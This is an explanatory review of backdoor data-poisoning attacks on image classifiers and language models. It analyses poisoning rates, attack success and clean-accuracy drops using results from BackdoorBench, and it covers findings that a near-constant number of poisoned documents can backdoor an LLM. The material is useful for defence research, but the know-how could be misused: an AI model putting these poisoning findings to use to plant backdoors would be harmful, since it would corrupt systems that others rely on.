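# Poisoning rate, trigger stealth and clean accuracy in backdoor attacks on neural networks

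## What is a backdoor attack, and how are its success and its cost measured?

In a backdoor attack, an attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training data to teach the model a hidden rule, called the backdoor. The model then gives an output the attacker chose whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. It handles other inputs normally, so it can still pass its ordinary tests. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration with a street-sign classifier that identified a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

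Backdoor attacks are a type of data poisoning. Many older poisoning attacks made a model worse at everything. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls these availability poisoning and notes that they usually show up in standard performance figures. A backdoor is harder to notice because it leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged or nearly unchanged.

### How poisoned examples install the rule

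CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as birds, trucks and cats. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK* that it was the most common test bed in 183 papers on backdoor defences. It has 50,000 training images, exactly 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

Suppose an attacker wants a CIFAR-10 classifier that will call anything a bird on command. The attacker takes 300 training pictures of other things, puts the same small black-and-white pattern in a corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird". Whoever trains the network then runs the normal procedure, which adjusts the network's weights to make a total penalty as small as possible. If $L$ scores how badly the network's output $f(x)$ fits the label $y$, the total, as Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural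 Networks and Possible Defences*, write it, is

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(f(x), y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y}),$$

where the tildes mark the altered images and their labels. The training procedure treats both sums alike.

Early in training, the network classifies a truck with the pattern as "truck". Its label is "bird", so the penalty is large, and Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that such badly fitted examples affect the weights most. The shared pattern is the only feature of the poisoned trucks, cats and ships that suggests "bird", so the easiest way to reduce the second sum is to treat the pattern as strong evidence for "bird". This change can leave the first sum almost unchanged because clean images lack the pattern. The learned link between the pattern and "bird" also carries over to images outside the training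 set.

This example is a dirty-label attack because the poisoned examples carry both the trigger and a false label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to real birds and keeps their correct label. The network can then fit the labels using bird features alone, so training puts much less pressure on it to use the trigger. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned data. A clean-image attack changes only the labels, and its trigger is a feature that some training images already have, such as a snowy background.

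The corner pattern is identical in every image, but a sample-specific trigger has a pixel pattern that varies from one input to the next. One example is a slight warp of the whole image, because the same geometric shift changes the pixels differently in each photograph.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's output. For a target class $t$ and a function $T$ that adds the trigger, Turner and colleagues define it as

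$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right].$$

The condition after the bar excludes images that belong to the target class, which leaves 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If the birds were included, an unpoisoned classifier would have an ASR of about 10%. Without them, its ASR is still slightly above zero. A classifier with 93% accuracy gets 7% of images wrong, and if its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it classifies a little under 1% of the other images as birds.

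If an attack has an ASR of 60%, the model may still misclassify some of the other 40% of triggered images, for example by labelling a marked truck as a ship. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a standardised set of tests for attacks and defences, therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still classifies correctly.

A backdoor attack can lower the model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The clean accuracy drop is the clean accuracy of an unpoisoned model minus that of the poisoned one, in percentage points.

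### Three meanings of stealth

Researchers use "stealthy" for at least three properties, and an attack can have one without the others.

An attack may use few poisoned examples, which can make them harder to screen out. According to NIST, software that removes suspicious examples from training data works better when a relatively large fraction of the data is poisoned.

The trigger may be hard for people to see. Trigger magnitude, the size of the change a trigger makes to an input, measures this, but the result depends on the norm, the mathematical measure of size. Turner and colleagues faded their corner pattern by adding a fixed amount, from 16 up to the full 255, to some pixel values and subtracting it from others. At 16, the largest change to any pixel value is 16. A three-by-three patch in three colour channels has 27 values, so the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares)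 is $16\sqrt{27} \approx 83$. Changing all 3,072 values in the picture by only 1.5 gives the same Euclidean norm, though the largest change is about a tenth the size. Neither norm captures everything a person would notice, such as a truck labelled "bird", which looks wrong however faint the trigger is.

The third property is no loss in clean accuracy, which Guo and colleagues call stealthiness at test time. A bright sticker on 50 training images might leave accuracy unchanged but still be obvious to anyone who opened the files.

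Few papers report all of these measures. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, only 9 of the 183 defence papers gave results on how stealthy the attacks were. About 48% of the defences at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences came with clean accuracy figures.

### A poisoning rate needs its denominator

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples as a share of the whole training set. The class poisoning rate is their number as a share of the training examples of the target class. In CIFAR-10, 300 poisoned birds are 6% of one class and 0.6% of the set. (With false labels the class count shifts slightly, because 300 relabelled pictures join 5,000 real birds and make up 5.7% of the enlarged class.)

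Authors state the poisoning rate as a share of one class or of the whole training set, and sometimes switch between the two within a paper. Turner and colleagues use the share of a class for clean-label attacks and the share of the set for dirty-label attacks, so 75 images are 1.5% in one experiment and 0.15% in another. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) redefines the rate for clean-label attacks alone, as a share of the target class, and sets it at 0.5, which is 5% of the whole set if there are ten equal classes.

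Measuring the poisoning rate against the whole training set also limits how high it can go in a clean-label attack. An attacker with one target class can poison only that class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10 but only 1% of CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. A 1% rate therefore means poisoning a tenth of the target class on CIFAR-10 and all of it on CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues met this limit on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, where poisoning an entire class still gave a lower rate than those they used for other attacks. They also found that 1% and 5% are the usual rates in the defence literature.

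Attacks with the same poisoning rate can change the training set in very different ways. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on all 5,000 images of a class, no unmarked example of that class remained, and the network misclassified the entire class whenever the trigger was absent. A dirty-label attack that takes 5,000 images from the other nine classes and relabels them as the target class has the same 10% poisoning rate, but it leaves every original image of the target class unchanged.

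### How small a drop can a test detect?

Measured accuracy is an estimate from a finite sample of images. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ images, the standard error of the measurement is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 93% accuracy on 10,000 images, this is about 0.26 percentage points. If two such models are tested on separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference between their measured accuracies is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 0.36 points. By the usual 95% criterion (1.96 standard errors), a drop in accuracy must reach about 0.7 points to be distinguishable from chance.

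The threshold varies by dataset. Wu and colleagues reported the accuracies below for an unpoisoned PreAct-ResNet18 network, and the remaining columns are calculated with the formula. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of everyday objects and animals.

| Dataset | Test images | Clean accuracy | Standard error, one model (points) | Standard error, difference (points) | Drop needed at 95% (points) |
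|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 93.65% | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 70.97% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 1.3 |
| GTSRB | 12,630 | 98.11% | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 57.81% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 1.4 |

Experimenters can estimate the difference in accuracy more precisely by testing both models on the same images. Two models tend to fail on the same hard pictures, so some of the random error cancels when their scores are subtracted. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, recommends such paired comparisons where practicable, and the arithmetic is the same for images. If, out of $n$ images, one model alone is right on $b$ and the other alone on $c$, the standard error of a small difference is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. Two 93% accurate models with unrelated mistakes would disagree in this way on about 1,300 of 10,000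 images, which again gives a standard error of 0.36 points. If they disagree on 500, it is 0.22 points.

A trained network also depends on the seed, a number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times, varying only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Most of this variation was luck with the particular test images, since runs in the top quarter on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, found a standard deviation of 0.20 points over 500 seeds of a smaller network and concluded that the seed alone could explain a half-point gap.

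By Jordan's figures, the difference in accuracy between two single runs on the same test images has a standard deviation of about 0.21 points from chance alone. Averaging five runs of each model reduces this to 0.09. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which more runs reduce, from data noise, which comes from the choice of test images and which more runs do not reduce. Backdoored networks may vary more between runs than Jordan's did, because Jordan found larger real differences between runs when training and test data came from different distributions, and poisoned training data differ from clean test data by design.

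A reported drop of 0.2 points from one pair of runs is therefore weak evidence that the attack lowers clean accuracy. A reported drop of zero is equally weak evidence that it doesn't, since a true drop of a few tenths of a point could easily go undetected.

### The unpoisoned control

A poisoned model's accuracy should be compared with that of a model trained by the same recipe on the same data without the poison. The recipe includes the architecture, the length of training and any data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), because each can change accuracy more than a backdoor does. Turner and colleagues had 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with augmentation and 87% without. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of unpoisoned networks of four designs ranged from 92.09% to 96.56%. A poisoned model compared with somebody else's published figure could appear to lose or gain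 several points for reasons unrelated to the attack.

Even with this control, a drop in clean accuracy can have causes other than the backdoor. Poisoning usually removes clean training examples, and a dirty-label attack also adds false labels. Either change can lower accuracy even if the network never learns to respond to the trigger.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared false labels alone with a backdoor attack. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (clothing). In one condition, they gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the images random wrong labels. For the backdoor, they relabelled the same share to a single target class and added a white square to each image. At 20% on the digits, random relabelling reduced the clean accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier,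 by 7.05 points. The backdoor reduced it by 0.25 points and had an ASR of 98.84%.

The square probably gives the classifier a way to fit the false labels without changing how it classifies ordinary digits. The tests had only 2,000 images and one fixed seed, so gaps of under a point mean little, but a seven-point gap is much too large to be noise. The result may not transfer to neural networks. Turner and colleagues remark that expressive models can memorise mislabelled examples without losing accuracy on clean data, and Khan and Abusaqer's most flexible classifier, a random forest, lost less than a point in every condition.

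If the trigger in a dirty-label attack is too faint for the network to detect, the poisoned examples are just mislabelled pictures, and clean accuracy may fall because the backdoor failed. To attribute a drop in clean accuracy to the backdoor itself, an experimenter needs two further controls, one model trained without the poisoned examples and another trained with the same false labels but no trigger.

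Another possible cause is a shortage of capacity, the range of functions a network can fit. Capacity grows with the network's size and shrinks with regularisation, which is any constraint on training that favours simpler functions, such as a penalty on large weights. A network with spare capacity could learn both the ordinary rule and the backdoor, while a tightly constrained one might have to misclassify some clean images to fit the poisoned ones.

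Does a backdoor reduce clean accuracy more when the attacker poisons fewer examples or uses a fainter trigger? If so, is the drop caused by the network's limited capacity, or are lost examples, false labels and an ambiguous trigger enough to explain it?

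## What happens to attack success and clean accuracy as the poisoning rate rises?

As an attacker poisons more of the training set, attack success usually climbs steeply and then levels off, while clean accuracy changes little. In BadNets, an early measurement of this relationship, Gu and colleagues added mislabeled copies of MNIST digits with triggers to the training set and varied the number of copies. With more copies, the network gave the attacker's label to more of the triggered digits and also made more mistakes on clean ones. They noted that the attack worked even when triggered images made up only 10% of the training data.

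The attacks caused very few extra mistakes on clean digits. In one set of experiments, Gu and colleagues ran 90 attacks, each using a single bright pixel to make the network misread one digit as another. An unpoisoned network had an error rate of 0.5%, and the backdoored networks ranged from 0.05 percentage points better to 0.17 points worse. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so two networks this accurate must differ by about 0.2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and even the worst of the 90 differed by less. Some attacks also needed a different step size or batch size for training to converge, which makes such fine comparisons less reliable.

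Gu and colleagues also attacked a detector, a network that finds traffic signs in a photograph and classifies them. They didn't vary the poisoning rate, but they tried three stickers as triggers. The stickers made the detector label 90% to 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average clean accuracy was 90.0% without poisoning and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% with it. If the test had 1,000 signs, sampling error could explain a drop of up to about 2.6 points, so only the drop to 87.1% would stand out.

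Accuracy on real speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, changed more than the averages did, falling from 88.3% with the unpoisoned detector to 82.9%, 76.3% and 84.7% under the three attacks. Chance could still explain all three drops, because they are measured against the same unpoisoned detector. If that detector happened to do well on speed-limit signs, all three attacks would appear to reduce accuracy.

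### Two fixed triggers at five poisoning rates

*Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, has a much more detailed sweep, covering poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% for a PreAct-ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10. Two of their dirty-label attacks use a fixed trigger. One, which they call BadNets, puts a white three-by-three patch in the bottom right corner. The other, Blended, mixes a Hello Kitty picture into the whole image at 20% strength. The same network scored 93.90% when trained without poison, and the drops below are relative to that figure.

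| Poisoning rate | Patch: ASR | Patch: clean accuracy | Patch: drop (points) | Blended: ASR | Blended: clean accuracy | Blended: drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.23% | 93.61% | 0.29 | 56.11% | 93.80% | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 50.06% | 93.76% | 0.14 | 93.30% | 93.68% | 0.22 |
| 1% | 74.73% | 93.14% | 0.76 | 94.88% | 93.76% | 0.14 |
| 5% | 88.74% | 92.64% | 1.26 | 99.62% | 93.67% | 0.23 |
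| 10% | 95.03% | 91.32% | 2.58 | 99.92% | 93.47% | 0.43 |

Attack success climbs steeply for both triggers, but at different poisoning rates. Blended already works on more than half of images at 0.1% poisoning and improves little after 0.5%. At 0.1%, the patch succeeds hardly more often than an unpoisoned network's ordinary mistakes would account for, and it is still improving at 10%. Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 10% cuts the patch's failures from about 11% of triggered images to 5%.

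When the patch fails to produce the attacker's label, the network nearly always classifies the image correctly. At 5% poisoning, 88.74% of triggered images got the attacker's label, 10.78% got their true label, and about 0.5% got some other wrong label.

The increases in ASR are much too large to be sampling error, which is at most about half a percentage point on 9,000 images. Wu and colleagues also repeated the sweep with five seeds and found similar curves with small standard deviations. The choice of images to poison can matter more than this random variation. In a later edition, Wu and colleagues compared random selection with three strategies based on how confidently an unpoisoned network classified each image. The strategies gave different ASRs at a 1% poisoning rate, but most did about equally well at 10%.

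Attack success also depends on the dataset. At 5% poisoning, the patch was less successful on CIFAR-100 and the traffic signs of GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. It was more successful again on Tiny ImageNet, where the experimenters had enlarged it. The success of the Blended attack varied least across the four datasets.

### Why attack success changes so much more than clean accuracy

The network learns the hidden rule only from the triggered examples. From the lowest to the highest rate in the table, the number of triggered examples rises a hundredfold, from 50 to 5,000, while the number of clean examples falls by only about a tenth, from 49,950 to 45,000.

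The same imbalance appears in each training step. If a share $r$ of the data is poisoned, the average gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, is

$$(1-r)\,g_{\text{clean}} + r\,g_{\text{poisoned}},$$

where the two $g$ terms are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned examples. Raising $r$ from 0.001 to 0.1 multiplies the weight on the second term by 100 and reduces the weight on the first from 0.999 to 0.9.

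In practice, training uses small random batches, which held 128 images in these experiments. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, about 88% of batches contain no poisoned images. At 1%, about 28% contain none, and at 10%, almost every batch contains several.

Wu and colleagues found that poisoned examples in the Blended attack had larger gradients than clean ones. The poisoned examples' gradients also pointed in more similar directions, probably because they all push the network towards the same class. This helps to explain how a small minority of examples can teach the network a backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, though, their combined effect was still weak.

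The supplement also reports how often the network forgets an example, meaning that it classifies the example correctly after one pass through the data and wrongly after the next. The network often forgot poisoned examples more than clean ones at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, and less at 5% and 10%. With very few poisoned examples, a network could also memorise each one without learning the trigger they share. It would then fit the training labels but not give the attacker's output on new triggered images.

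ASR levels off once the network gives nearly every triggered image the attacker's label, because further poisoned examples then have few errors to correct and ASR can't go above 100%. Clean accuracy stays nearly constant because the training set still has thousands of correctly labelled examples of every class, and the network can use the trigger to tell which images should get the attacker's label instead.

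### Which drops in clean accuracy are real?

At the higher poisoning rates, the patch clearly lowers clean accuracy, by 1.26 points at 5% and 2.58 points at 10%. Both drops are well above the threshold of about 0.7 points for CIFAR-10 and far larger than the seed variation that Jordan measured.

The drop of 0.76 points at 1% only just passes the threshold. The table has ten comparisons, so one result this size could easily occur by chance, although it fits the upward trend. The two smaller patch drops and all five Blended drops do not reach the threshold. Wu and colleagues reported only ASR from their five-seed repeats, so each clean accuracy comes from a single run.

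The clean accuracy of the unpoisoned network is also uncertain. The 2022 edition by Wu and colleagues gives 93.90% for this network on CIFAR-10, and the 2024 edition gives 93.65%. This 0.25-point gap is larger than four of the five drops under Blended. If the lower figure were the right baseline, Blended would appear to improve clean accuracy at those four rates.

Results from other architectures help show whether a drop in clean accuracy is an effect of poisoning or comes from a baseline that was high by chance. The table below compares the triggers at 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues trained the first five networks from scratch and fine-tuned the last, ViT-B/16, from an ImageNet-pretrained model. The final column gives the approximate drop needed to pass the 95% criterion.

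| Network | Unpoisoned accuracy | Patch: ASR | Patch: drop (points) | Blended: ASR | Blended: drop (points) | Drop needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.90% | 95.03% | 2.58 | 99.92% | 0.43 | 0.7 |
| VGG-19 | 91.38% | 95.93% | 2.02 | 99.12% | 1.21 | 0.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 86.82% | 89.68% | 2.49 | 98.79% | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 84.44% | 93.39% | 1.99 | 98.76% | 1.01 | 1.0 |
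| EfficientNet-B3 | 64.69% | 9.51% | 7.21 | 87.76% | −0.42 | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.56% | 94.11% | 1.98 | 99.72% | 0.09 | 0.6 |

The patch lowers accuracy on all six networks by more than sampling error can explain. Blended clearly does so only on VGG-19, and its result on MobileNet is borderline. Blended lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point on average, so it may well have a small real effect at a 10% poisoning rate, but single runs aren't enough to determine how large.

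### Why does the more visible patch cost more?

Blended is a useful control for the patch because, at any given poisoning rate, both attacks replace the same number of clean images with falsely labeled poisoned ones. Lost data and false labels alone therefore can't explain why the patch lowers PreAct-ResNet18's clean accuracy by 2.58 points and Blended lowers it by only 0.43.

The training curves suggest a reason. With most triggers, the network fits poisoned examples faster than clean ones, but Wu and colleagues found that the patch was an exception. Loss on the patched training examples stayed relatively high, even though the trained network responded to the patch in most test images. They suspect that data augmentation cuts the small patch off some training images.

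If so, the same process could also explain the drop in clean accuracy, though Wu and colleagues don't say so. A truck image that has lost its patch but kept the label "airplane" is a mislabelled image. The network can't use the trigger to predict the label, so it has to memorise the image or become more likely to classify trucks as airplanes.

A common form of augmentation shifts each picture at random by up to four pixels along each axis, which gives nine possible shifts per axis. A three-pixel patch in the bottom-right corner disappears if the picture moves three or four pixels right or down. Some of the patch therefore survives with probability $(7/9)^2$, or about 60%, and the other 40% of poisoned images lose it entirely. At a 10% poisoning rate, about 4% of the pictures in each pass through the data would then have a false label and no trigger.

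A larger patch should survive more often and do less damage. Wu and colleagues varied the patch width on PreAct-ResNet18, and their results fit this prediction closely. The last column is calculated assuming four-pixel shifts.

| Patch width (pixels) | ASR | Clean accuracy | Drop (points) | Images that would lose the whole patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.61% | 88.81% | 5.09 | 69% |
| 2 | 90.23% | 90.20% | 3.70 | 56% |
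| 3 | 95.03% | 91.32% | 2.58 | 40% |
| 4 | 96.94% | 92.12% | 1.78 | 21% |
| 5 | 97.87% | 93.24% | 0.66 | 0% |

I would be a mistake to treat this as proof.

 

The calculation depends on how the experimenters trained their networks, and their accounts differ. The 2022 edition describes training without extras such as augmentation, while the later editions cite augmentation to explain why networks learn the patch slowly. An accuracy of 93.9% suggests augmentation, since Turner and colleagues reached only 87% without it. A tiny patch may also be hard for a network to detect even when it is intact, which would have much the same effect. In either case, false labels that the network can't link to a trigger lower clean accuracy, and the drop isn't evidence that the backdoor is using up capacity.

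EfficientNet-B3 is an extreme case. It hardly learned the patch backdoor, with an ASR of 9.51%, yet it lost 7.21 points of clean accuracy. We would expect this if most of the poisoned images acted as mislabelled images. But another fixed trigger, a smooth low-frequency pattern, reached an ASR of 80% on the same network, and clean accuracy still fell by 7.7 points. The network trained poorly even on clean data, so its results may be erratic.

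### The fall from 99% to 92% at a 10% rate

Wu and colleagues report a much sharper drop in backdoored networks' accuracy on a set of clean images, from 99% at 5% poisoning to 92% at 10%. They were studying fine-tuning, a defence that retrains a suspect network on a small amount of clean data, in this case 5% of the training set. In the 2024 edition, they identify the attack as Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack, a clean-label attack, and attribute the drop to a poorer fit to clean data at high poisoning rates.

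The fit is probably poorer because a 10% poisoning rate puts the trigger on every training example in the target class, as in Turner and colleagues' own test. The network can then learn to recognise the class by the trigger alone.

If this explanation is right, the network fails on one of ten equal classes and performs normally on the other nine, so it should keep nine-tenths of its usual accuracy. For PreAct-ResNet18, that is 84.5%. The supplement by Wu and colleagues reports 84.59% for the label-consistent attack and 84.48% for SIG, a clean-label attack that uses faint stripes. For VGG-19, the predicted accuracy is 82.2%, and the measured values are 82.21% and 81.69%, in the same order. For ViT-B/16, the predicted accuracy is 86.9%, and the measured values are 86.87% and 87.01%. At 5% poisoning, when half the target class is still unmarked, PreAct-ResNet18's accuracy is above 93% under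 both attacks.

The 92% on the fine-tuning images is a little higher than the 89% or so (nine-tenths of 99%) that this account predicts. Those images came from the training data, so the network had been trained on marked versions of the target-class pictures and may have recognised some of the originals.

The effect of fine-tuning is consistent with this. At 10% poisoning, it raised clean accuracy under the label-consistent attack from 84.59% to 90.83% and cut ASR from 99.92% to 11.34%, presumably because the clean data taught the network what unmarked members of the class look like. At 5%, it reduced ASR only from 99.50% to 96.34%, so this backdoor was much easier to remove at the higher poisoning rate. The rate made less difference for the two fixed dirty-label triggers. At both rates, fine-tuning nearly eliminated the patch backdoor but left Blended's ASR above 96%.

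### The same rate on a much larger dataset

Wu and colleagues also tried both fixed triggers on ImageNet at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Clean accuracy was 69.21% with the patch and 69.24% with Blended, compared with 72.33% for an unpoisoned network. The three-point gap is far too large to be sampling error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but it may reflect different training recipes, because the unpoisoned figure came from a public leaderboard. Accuracy was nearly identical under the two attacks even though they differed greatly in strength, which makes this explanation more likely.

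The ASRs don't depend on that baseline. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the patch reached 75.86% on ImageNet, compared with 1.23% on CIFAR-10, and Blended reached 98.59%, compared with 56.11%. The datasets differ in many ways, including the size of the images and the number of images poisoned at a given rate. A rate of 0.1% is 50 images in CIFAR-10 and nearly 1,300 in ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images.

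## Does the share of poisoned data matter, or the number of poisoned examples?

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the patch attack failed on CIFAR-10 but mostly worked on ImageNet. The number of poisoned images explains this much better than the rate does. Nearly 1,300 patched images on ImageNet gave an ASR between the ASRs for 500 and 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, and the same was true of the Blended attack. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so a better test keeps the number of poisoned examples fixed and changes only the amount of clean data.

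Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran that test on language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained each version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

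The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise above 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data for the largest and smallest models, that is

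$$\frac{420{,}000}{260\text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{12\text{ billion}} = 0.0035\%.$$

The shares differ by a factor of about 22, yet the attack worked about equally well. A hundred poisoned documents failed to backdoor the smallest model, even though they made up 0.0014% of its data, almost nine times the share that was enough for the 13B model.

The larger models were also trained on more clean data. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so the extra parameters might strengthen a backdoor while the extra clean data weakens it, and the two effects could cancel. The runs with half and double the usual amount of text varied only the amount of data and also gave similar results, but they cover only a fourfold range.

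### Why would a fixed number be enough?

To look for an explanation, Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training snapshots, from the halfway point, mixing in poisoned data at rates from 0.1% to 5%. When they plotted ASR against the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on so far, the curves for the different rates nearly overlapped.

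The amount of clean data the model had already trained on made no clear difference either. Three models resumed training from snapshots taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, using batches that contained only poison and the same learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each weight update). All three had a high ASR after four of these batches.

When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data.

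A gradient step is one update of the weights, and training makes one per batch. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so 512 poisoned examples are spread over five batches if each is 10% poison, but fit in one batch if it is 50% poison. Spreading them out gives the model five updates from poisoned data, each calculated after the previous one has taken effect, while a single update can change the weights only by a limited amount.

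This would explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant. If someone scatters 250 poisoned documents through billions of tokens, nearly every one lands in a different batch, so the model takes about 250 training steps that include poison, however many clean batches lie between them. The clean batches would matter only if they undid the learning, and in these experiments they did so slowly, with ASR declining over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. Souly and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis for others to test, and I would treat it as no more than that.

 

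The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends partly on the learning rate. When experimenters fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack success rate above 80% from 90 to 20. No single count, including 250, therefore applies to every training setup.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

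Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, some of which taught it to answer in German after the trigger. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Those counts are 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

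They fitted a formula to these results, with $\beta$ for the number of poisoned examples and $n$ for the size of the dataset:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}.$$

For a fixed ASR, the number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five to $\beta$. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well over the range they tested, so this formula summarizes the data but is a poor basis for extrapolation. The formula they fitted to the Pythia results does not depend on dataset size.

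They found the same weak dependence when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present.

The backdoors were mostly specific to their triggers. Souly and colleagues report "clean accuracy", which here means the share of untriggered prompts on which the backdoor stays inactive, and "near-trigger accuracy", the same share for prompts with a similar but wrong trigger. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, had an ASR of 96%, a clean accuracy of 100% and a near-trigger accuracy of 93%. In Pythia, batches made up entirely of poisoned examples did not reduce clean accuracy but somewhat lowered near-trigger accuracy, which recovered quickly once clean training resumed.

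### How the number varies

The same small number of poisoned examples can have a clear effect with one trigger and almost none with another. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with ten poisoned images and compared them with networks that had never seen the trigger. Ten images with the Blended trigger raised the attack success rate by about 11 percentage points on average over three runs. Ten images with a patch trigger raised it by 0.1 points in a single run.

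Some backdoors in language models need far more than 250 examples. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that 2,500 poisoned documents gave a success rate of only 1.4% for a harder behaviour that had to survive later clean training. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found in *SilentCall* that, across 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share. They also found that most backdoors fired without the trigger once poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones.

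A study of DNA models seems to point to a threshold in the share of poisoned data instead. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained two models to predict DNA sequences, one with 100 million parameters and one with 800 million, and increased the poison during each run. The backdoor made a model write a fixed sequence after a short trigger motif. No trigger worked until poison made up about 0.35% of the data seen so far, and those that ever worked were close to their maximum effect by about 1%.

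But the count and the share rose together within each run, so these results don't show which one mattered. The counts were also large, reaching about 27,000 poisoned examples for the 800M model (2% of about 1.34 million training sequences), over a hundred times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed.

One trigger did not work in the 800M model at any dose. That model reads DNA in blocks of six bases, and the trigger's last block is the third most common in the training data, with about 31 million occurrences. To install the backdoor, the poisoned examples had to change what the model predicts after that block, but ordinary occurrences outnumbered poisoned ones by more than a thousand to one. For the two triggers that worked, the ratio was about 250 to one or a little less. A slightly longer version of the failed trigger worked in the 100M model, which reads one base at a time,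 so the motif itself was probably not the obstacle.

Clean data can dilute poison if it contradicts the rule that the poisoned examples teach. Most clean text has nothing to do with a rare trigger phrase, which may be why adding so much of it had so little effect on the attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Koilakos and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DNA model on 50,000 sequences, about a third of which contained sites resembling the trigger. With 860 poisoned sequences the ASR was 11.8%, and with 1,720 it was 76.0%. Poisoning all 17,196 trigger-like sites raised it to 99.6%, but the model then also produced the attacker's output on 32.0% of natural near-matches, up from almost none at 1,720. It never did so on sequences without a trigger. By that stage, the training data had no clean examples from which the model could learn to treat near-matches normally.

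### When more clean data strengthens the backdoor

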